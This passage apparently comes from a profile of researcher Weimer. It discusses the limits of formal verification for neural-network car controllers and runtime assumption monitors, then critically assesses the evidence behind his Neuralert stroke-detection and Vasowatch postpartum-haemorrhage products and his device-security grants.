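A faster tool does not correct errors in the model. The racing-car proofs assumed that every beam returns the true distance to the nearest wall. In a real hallway, a shiny surface can deflect a beam so that it never returns, and the car registers open space where there is a wall.

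Ivanov and colleagues measured the effect by testing all 12 of the 21-beam controllers in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. Each controller made ten runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with them exposed. The table groups the controllers by training algorithm and by whether Verisig had proved them safe.

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
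|---|---|---|
| DDPG, proved safe (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, no proof (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, proved safe (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, no proof (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The two DDPG controllers with proofs crashed in 18 of 20 runs once the surfaces were exposed. The proofs are still correct, but they didn't cover missing beams, and a correct proof can provide little assurance when its assumptions don't hold.

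In the covered hallway, controllers with a proof were safe in 91% of runs and controllers without one in 90%, so having a proof did not separate good controllers from bad. Ivanov and colleagues concluded that the proofs were strongly correlated with safe behaviour there, but the results mainly show that the model was fairly accurate when the beams worked as expected.

The difficulty of the proof may be more informative. The five TD3 controllers that Verisig proved safe needed pieces 0.5 cm wide, and each had nine safe runs out of ten with the surfaces exposed. The two DDPG controllers needed pieces 0.2 cm wide, which suggests that small changes in their inputs affected them more. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from seven controllers with ten runs each.

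The group reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five beams near the corner. The share of safe runs fell to 24% for one of the verified DDPG controllers, compared with 75% and 83% for two of the TD3 controllers. But the group could not train a controller that worked reliably with the missing beams, so it had no robust controller to verify.

Later studies included sensor errors in the verification problem. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022), the model adds random noise to the distance each beam reports. This is more realistic than assuming perfect sensors, but a slightly wrong distance is a milder fault than failing to detect a wall. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) returns to the racing car and classifies the reflections as adversarial noise, meaning errors as harmful as those an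 opponent would choose.

### Checking the assumptions while the car drives

No model can include every detail of a real environment, such as every shiny door, so the Penn group kept the proof and added monitors that check during the drive whether its assumptions still hold. Ivan Ruchkin and other Penn researchers, including Ivanov and Lee but not Weimer, published such a method in 2022. Each monitor estimates the probability that one assumption is true, and the program combines these estimates into a confidence that the proof applies.

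Suppose one monitor gives a 95% probability that the sensors are working as modelled, and another gives a 90% probability that the car is moving as modelled. If the proof needs both assumptions and they are independent, the combined confidence is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. If nobody knows how they are related, the safe figure is 85%, because in the worst case the two failures never happen together and their probabilities add up to 15%.

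In the hallway, a monitor of this kind could react when several neighbouring beams suddenly register open space. It would still need to trigger a useful response, such as braking, because detecting that a proof no longer applies doesn't make the car safe.

The method also depends on the monitor being *calibrated*, meaning that the assumption holds in about 90% of the cases to which the monitor gives 90%. Neural networks are often overconfident, and a correct average can hide the problem. Suppose a network reports 90% confidence on each of 1,000 photographs, half of them sharp and half blurred, and is right on 900. If it is right on 98% of the sharp photographs and 82% of the blurred ones, it is underconfident on the sharp ones and overconfident on the blurred ones.

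In a 2021 paper, Jang, Lee and Weimer presented a method for correcting a classifier's confidence in its answers. It degrades images in ways that remove detail without changing the correct answer, such as shrinking a picture of a dog. It then groups the images by how the classifier responds to the degraded copies and corrects the confidence of each group separately. The method is practical for large networks because it doesn't require retraining, and it outperformed other calibration methods on several image collections, including the very large ImageNet.

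Those experiments tested image classifiers, not cars. The correction also relies on examples with known answers, so it can fail when conditions differ from those in the examples. A monitor calibrated in a hallway with matt walls could report high confidence and be wrong in one with glass doors, where the car would need the monitor most.

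## Patient monitors, two companies and device security

The Penn group could prove properties of its racing car because it had equations for how the car moves. Nobody has comparable equations for a patient recovering from heart surgery, so Weimer's medical monitors are based on clinical recordings. He co-founded two companies to bring such monitors into hospitals. Neuralert's product is meant to detect strokes in patients hospitalized for something else, and Vasowatch's is meant to predict dangerous bleeding after childbirth. Weimer has a personal interest in how well both products perform, and he is also the last-named author of the main paper on each.

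### Why hospitals miss strokes

Patients who have a stroke in hospital tend to wait longer for treatment and do worse than people who have one elsewhere. Of the roughly 800,000 strokes in the United States each year, 5% to 17% (40,000 to 136,000) happen to people already in hospital. Most follow an operation or another procedure. A patient who is asleep or groggy from an anaesthetic doesn't report a weak arm, and staff test arm strength only at intervals. *Derivation and Validation of an Algorithm to Detect Stroke Using Arm Accelerometry* (Messé, Kasner and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies in which about 2 to 10 hours passed between the last time a patient seemed well and when someone noticed symptoms.

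Those hours matter because doctors can dissolve the clot with drugs or pull it out of the artery, but both treatments help less the later they start, and after too long a delay the patient no longer qualifies for them.

Neuralert relies on arm weakness, which occurs in about three-quarters of strokes. Some strokes also cause neglect, in which the patient ignores one side of the body and moves the arm on that side less, even if it is strong. The monitor would miss a stroke that affects only speech or vision, because both arms would still move normally.

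### From two wristbands to an alarm

On each wrist, the patient wears a band with an accelerometer, the sensor that counts steps in a fitness watch. Software in the cloud compares the movement of the two arms and alerts staff on their mobile devices if the difference suggests a stroke, according to *Neuralert*, from the Penn Center for Health Care Transformation and Innovation. Someone then has to examine the patient.

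Comparing the arms is hard because healthy people also move one arm more than the other. They have a dominant hand, they lie on one side, and they may have a drip in one arm. Weimer looked for quantities that such differences cannot change, a parameter-invariant approach he had already used for meals and low oxygen.

As a simplified example, suppose a healthy patient's arms produce 60 and 40 units of movement while awake, and 6 and 4 while asleep. The difference falls from 20 to 2, but dividing it by the total movement gives 0.2 both times, so sleep doesn't affect the result. After a stroke, the same patient might produce 60 and 5, which gives 0.85. The real algorithm combines several measures of this kind in a classification tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that the researchers fitted to recordings from patients.

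A healthy patient lying on one arm could also score 0.85 for a while. The algorithm therefore analyzes several stretches of recent data at once, each 15 to 90 minutes long. Shorter stretches allow earlier detection, while longer ones are more accurate. An alarm goes off if the data in any stretch looks like a stroke.

Because the algorithm doesn't compare patients with their own earlier movement, it is useful for someone who wakes from surgery already weak on one side and has no healthy recording. For the same reason, an arm weakened by an old stroke could set it off, so the intended users are patients whose arms were equally strong to begin with.

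After each alarm, the system pauses for an hour. If another alarm follows within four hours of the last, the next pause is an hour longer, up to a maximum of four. A patient who kept triggering it would cause alarms at hours 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22, which is eight on the first day, and then six a day. The pauses put a firm limit on false alarms, but they do so by switching the monitor off. If a patient had a stroke at the start of a four-hour pause, the system could not raise an alarm until the pause ended.

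### The 2023 study

Messé is a neurologist at Penn and Neuralert's other co-founder. Weimer is the only computer scientist among the paper's 11 authors, so the algorithm is very probably mostly his work. Both men disclosed equity in Neuralert, which has licensed the algorithm. The other nine reported no conflicts of interest.

The team recruited patients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania between May 2018 and November 2021. To build the algorithm, they recorded 77 patients with a recent stroke and arm weakness, and 123 without a stroke, for an average of 2.7 hours each. They then tested it on new patients, 33 with a stroke and 167 without, for an average of 20.8 hours each. The test patients wore a different device, a Samsung smartwatch.

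Messé and colleagues reported results for two alarm settings in detail. The ranges in brackets cover the middle half of patients.

| Setting | Median false alarms per patient per day | Median time to detection | Strokes detected within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive | 1.1 (0–2.2) | 29 minutes (11–58) | 76% |
| More sensitive | 3.6 (2.1–5.0) | 15 minutes (8–74) | 91% |

The 74 minutes looks odd beside the 91%, probably because the researchers added an estimated delay for alarm pauses to the detection times but not to the percentages. The sensitive setting causes more false alarms and therefore more pauses, which add to its detection time.

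No patient had a stroke while wearing the bands. The stroke patients were already weak when recording began, so "time to detection" means how much recording the algorithm needed before it raised an alarm. The researchers think the alarm might come sooner if a stroke began while the patient was wearing the bands. Short stretches of data would fill up with post-stroke movement as they did in the study, and longer ones, which would mix healthy and weak movement, could only add alarms. This reasoning is sound if a patient's arms behave the same way in the first half hour of a stroke as they do after admission to a stroke unit, but the study has no data on that.

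The two groups also differed in ways that could make the algorithm seem more accurate than it is. All the patients without strokes in the test group had just had heart, chest or blood vessel surgery, while the stroke patients had not necessarily had surgery. About 85% of the stroke patients were in intensive care or a step-down unit, compared with 34% of the others. Most of the strokes were moderate or severe, and a mild one that leaves the arm slightly clumsy would be harder to detect.

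With 33 strokes, the 76% could easily be off by 15 percentage points in either direction. The paper's comparisons between groups of patients are even weaker. Detection took a median of 32 minutes in intensive care and 17 minutes on ordinary wards, and the researchers treat this as no difference because it was not statistically significant. With so few stroke patients on ordinary wards, even a large real difference could fail to reach significance. The test also included only two left-handed stroke patients.

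Khan, Shah and colleagues reviewed wearable stroke detectors in *AI-integrated smartwatch monitoring for early detection of stroke and hemorrhage* (2026) and rated the risk of bias in this small field as moderate to high. They objected that studies used clear-cut cases and alarm thresholds that researchers had picked ad hoc. They also wrote that no study had tested its algorithm on an independent group, which is too harsh on Messé and colleagues, who did use new patients, though from the same hospital. In STROKE ALARM, a Swedish feasibility study covered in the review, nearly everyone who wore the bands had false alarms and nobody had a stroke.

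A rate of 1.1 false alarms a day is a bigger burden than it sounds, because strokes are rare even in high-risk patients. Suppose 100 surgical patients wear the bands for five days and two of them have a stroke. At one false alarm per patient per day, staff would answer about 500 false alarms to catch at most two strokes. That may still be worthwhile, since checking whether a patient can hold up both arms takes little time and a missed stroke can disable someone for life. Messé and colleagues point out that hospitals already tolerate worse alarm rates. In one intensive care study, one type of heart-rhythm alarm sounded 4.5 times per patient per day, and only 0.3% of those alarms needed action.

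### What the 1,200-patient trial can show

Neuralert is now running the study that the 2023 paper called for, in which patients put on the bands before any stroke happens. It plans to enrol 1,200 adults who are having heart or blood vessel surgery and are at high risk of stroke, either because of the operation itself or because of factors such as an earlier stroke or being 80 or older. ClinicalTrialsFinder's *Neuralert Stroke Monitor Trial* lists the trial as recruiting, with a start date of 26 March 2026. Syfrah, another site that republishes trial records, gives an expected completion date of July 2028. As of December 2026, no results are known.

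According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Neuralert Stroke Monitor Trial*, the trial's targets are for the monitor to average fewer than 2 false alarms per patient per day and to detect significantly more strokes than a device that gives 2 random alerts per day.

The trial's false-alarm target is harder to meet than it looks because it is a mean, which a few patients with many false alarms can push up. The 2023 study reported medians. At the less sensitive setting, the median was 1.1 false alarms a day, and a quarter of the patients without strokes had at least 2.2. The more sensitive setting, with a median of 3.6, would almost certainly miss the target. According to Vanderbilt's publicity, Neuralert can spot a stroke in as little as 15 minutes, but in the 2023 study that was the median time at the more sensitive setting.

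The other target is easier. If random alerts arrive independently at an average of 2 per day, the chance that at least one falls within w hours of a stroke is

1 − e^(−2w/24)

This is 8% for one hour, 22% for three hours and 63% for 12 hours. The baseline depends heavily on how soon an alert must come to count as a detection, and the public summary of the trial gives no time limit.

In the three-hour case, for example, if 2% of the patients, or 24 people, had a stroke, random alerts would catch about five of them. Catching 10 would be enough to beat chance at the usual 5% significance level, even though the monitor would miss the other 14. Even if the device passed this test, doctors would still need to look at the share of strokes it detected before relying on it.

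Every patient in the trial wears the bands, so there is no unmonitored group for comparison, and the trial cannot show whether the monitor improves recovery. The researchers will record how long it takes to detect each stroke, both by Neuralert and by any means, which could show whether the bands detect strokes sooner than nurses do.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Neuralert Stroke Monitor Pilot Trial* describes a smaller trial designed to monitor 50 patients for up to five days each and check whether the Wi-Fi connection holds, the alerts fit into the staff's routine and patients tolerate the bands. The pilot started in December 2024, and Tundra Space's *The Neuralert Stroke Monitor Pilot Trial* lists its completion date as May 2027, so the main trial began before the pilot was due to finish.

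### A breakthrough device that is not yet on the market

In July 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) designated Neuralert a Breakthrough Device. The programme is for promising devices aimed at life-threatening or severely disabling conditions. The FDA gives their makers more advice and prioritises their applications for review. Neuralert still needs a separate marketing authorisation before the device can be sold, and none is known as of December 2026.

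The designation covers a device meant to "detect the onset of asymmetric movement" in hospital patients at risk of stroke, according to the wording quoted in Penn Center for Innovation's *FDA awards Neuralert Technologies Breakthrough Device designation*. That purpose is narrower than detecting stroke. Messé and colleagues say the company received the designation as a result of their data, but the FDA granted it four months before they finished enrolling patients, so it can't have been based on the complete results.

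*Time* magazine also named Neuralert one of the best inventions of 2022, which is good publicity but not clinical evidence. The Penn Center for Health Care Transformation and Innovation, which supported the project, claims that Neuralert detects strokes ten times faster than current care, but this is also publicity. The figure seems to compare the study's 15 to 29 minutes with the hours that other researchers measured in other patients. A fair comparison would use both times from the same strokes, which the new trial should provide.

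### Vasowatch and bleeding after childbirth

After a birth, the uterus normally contracts and squeezes shut the blood vessels that supplied the placenta. If the muscle is exhausted, it can stay slack, a condition called uterine atony, and the mother may lose a dangerous amount of blood within minutes. Staff usually judge the loss by eye, and heart rate and blood pressure don't change until late in the bleeding.

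Weimer founded Vasowatch with Stefanie Modri, a labour and delivery nurse who teaches at Penn's nursing school. Their first design, the Momitor, would shine light into the skin of an arm or leg to look for signs that the body was diverting blood to its vital organs, which happens before the usual vital signs get worse. NIH's *Momitor* (2022) records a grant of $244,683 to the company for this work from May 2022 to April 2024.

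The current product, VIBRANT, tries to predict the bleeding instead. It follows the mother's heart rate during labour and looks for patterns that suggest the uterine muscle is tiring. Vasowatch says this can warn staff hours before delivery, early enough to prepare drugs and blood. Predicting the bleeding is harder than detecting it, because VIBRANT has to infer the muscle's state from the heartbeat and then forecast how the muscle will behave after the birth.

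Trout, Modri and colleagues presented the method in *VIBRANT* at a connected health conference in New York in June 2025. The figures come from the company, Vasowatch, which says the algorithm identifies 80% of the life-threatening cases of atony that current care misses. Innovations of the World's *Vasowatch*, a promotional profile, says the team tested the algorithm on data from 525 women who gave birth at Pennsylvania Hospital in 2021, and that early warnings could prevent up to 60% of haemorrhages.

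The 80% means little without a false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flagged every woman would find 100%. If current care missed 20 cases in 1,000 births, VIBRANT would find 16 of them, but if it also flagged one in ten of the other 980 women, it would add 98 false warnings. That might be acceptable, since the response to a warning is mostly preparation, and an unused blood product can go back to the blood bank. A hospital would still want to know the false-alarm rate, and also how many severe cases the 80% is based on, since 525 births would normally include only a few.

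The 60% figure is a projection. In the observational study, researchers recorded what happened without changing anyone's care, so the study could not show that a warning prevents bleeding. Showing that would require a trial in which staff act on the warnings. According to the profile, Vasowatch had no revenue yet and hoped for FDA premarket approval, the agency's most demanding route to market, by 2028.

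### Better experiments and safer firmware

Weimer's largest individual grant at Vanderbilt, an NSF CAREER Award, grew out of these two products. It is worth more than $570,000 and uses stroke detection and postpartum haemorrhage as test cases, according to Vanderbilt University's *Weimer receives NSF CAREER Award to improve safety and efficacy*. The project runs from April 2024 to March 2029.

According to the grant's abstract on CPS-VO's *Career* page, existing design methods need either plenty of clean data or an accurate simulator, and medicine has neither. Developers therefore have to experiment on patients, which is slow, costly and sometimes risky. Yet the people who plan the experiment often work separately from those who design the learned component, so the data may not be what is needed to assess safety. The stroke study, for example, collected more than 4,000 hours of test recordings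 but included only two left-handed people with strokes.

Weimer's plan has three stages. Before an experiment, a model of the system would help decide what data to collect. During the experiment, software would store the data so that any later tampering is detectable. Afterwards, the researchers would combine the new data with older evidence to make the strongest safety case they can. One goal for the stroke monitor is to adapt it to each patient while guaranteeing a maximum number of false alarms. The published algorithm already guarantees a maximum, but it does so by pausing, which leaves patients unmonitored. The useful advance would be to keep the guarantee without these gaps in monitoring.

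The other projects deal with security. A stroke monitor that sends its data over hospital Wi-Fi can fail because of a bad algorithm or a software flaw, and an attacker who silences it can make it miss a stroke. In 2024 Kevin Leach and Weimer won a $2 million contract from the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, a US government agency, for a project called BALAM-D. Manufacturers normally fix a flaw by changing the source code, translating it into the binary code that the device runs, and reinstalling the software. BALAM-D aims to find and repair flaws directly in the binary code, which would help when the source code is unavailable and shorten the time that devices stay vulnerable.

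According to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt researchers receive $2 million ARPA-H contract to improve software security*, the work was to start in June 2024 and last two years, with Neuralert taking part. Weimer was therefore involved both as a university researcher and as co-founder of Neuralert, which was supplying a device. Other researchers lead the two security projects, with Leach as principal investigator of BALAM-D and Himanshu Neema heading ARMOR-H, which is worth up to $7 million.

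### What Weimer has said about safe medical systems

Weimer presents his research as a response to problems he met while building products. When the CAREER award was announced, he said it addressed "foundational technical challenges I've identified through my experience" with real medical devices. The grant is about particular machines used on particular patients, not the risks of advanced AI in general.

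Weimer gave a talk called "Market-Informed Design for Safe Autonomous Medical Systems" at Vanderbilt on 21 September 2023. The abstract in Vanderbilt's announcement opens by describing computer systems that interact with patients and clinicians as safety-critical. The title suggests that designers should consider early on what hospitals will buy and use.
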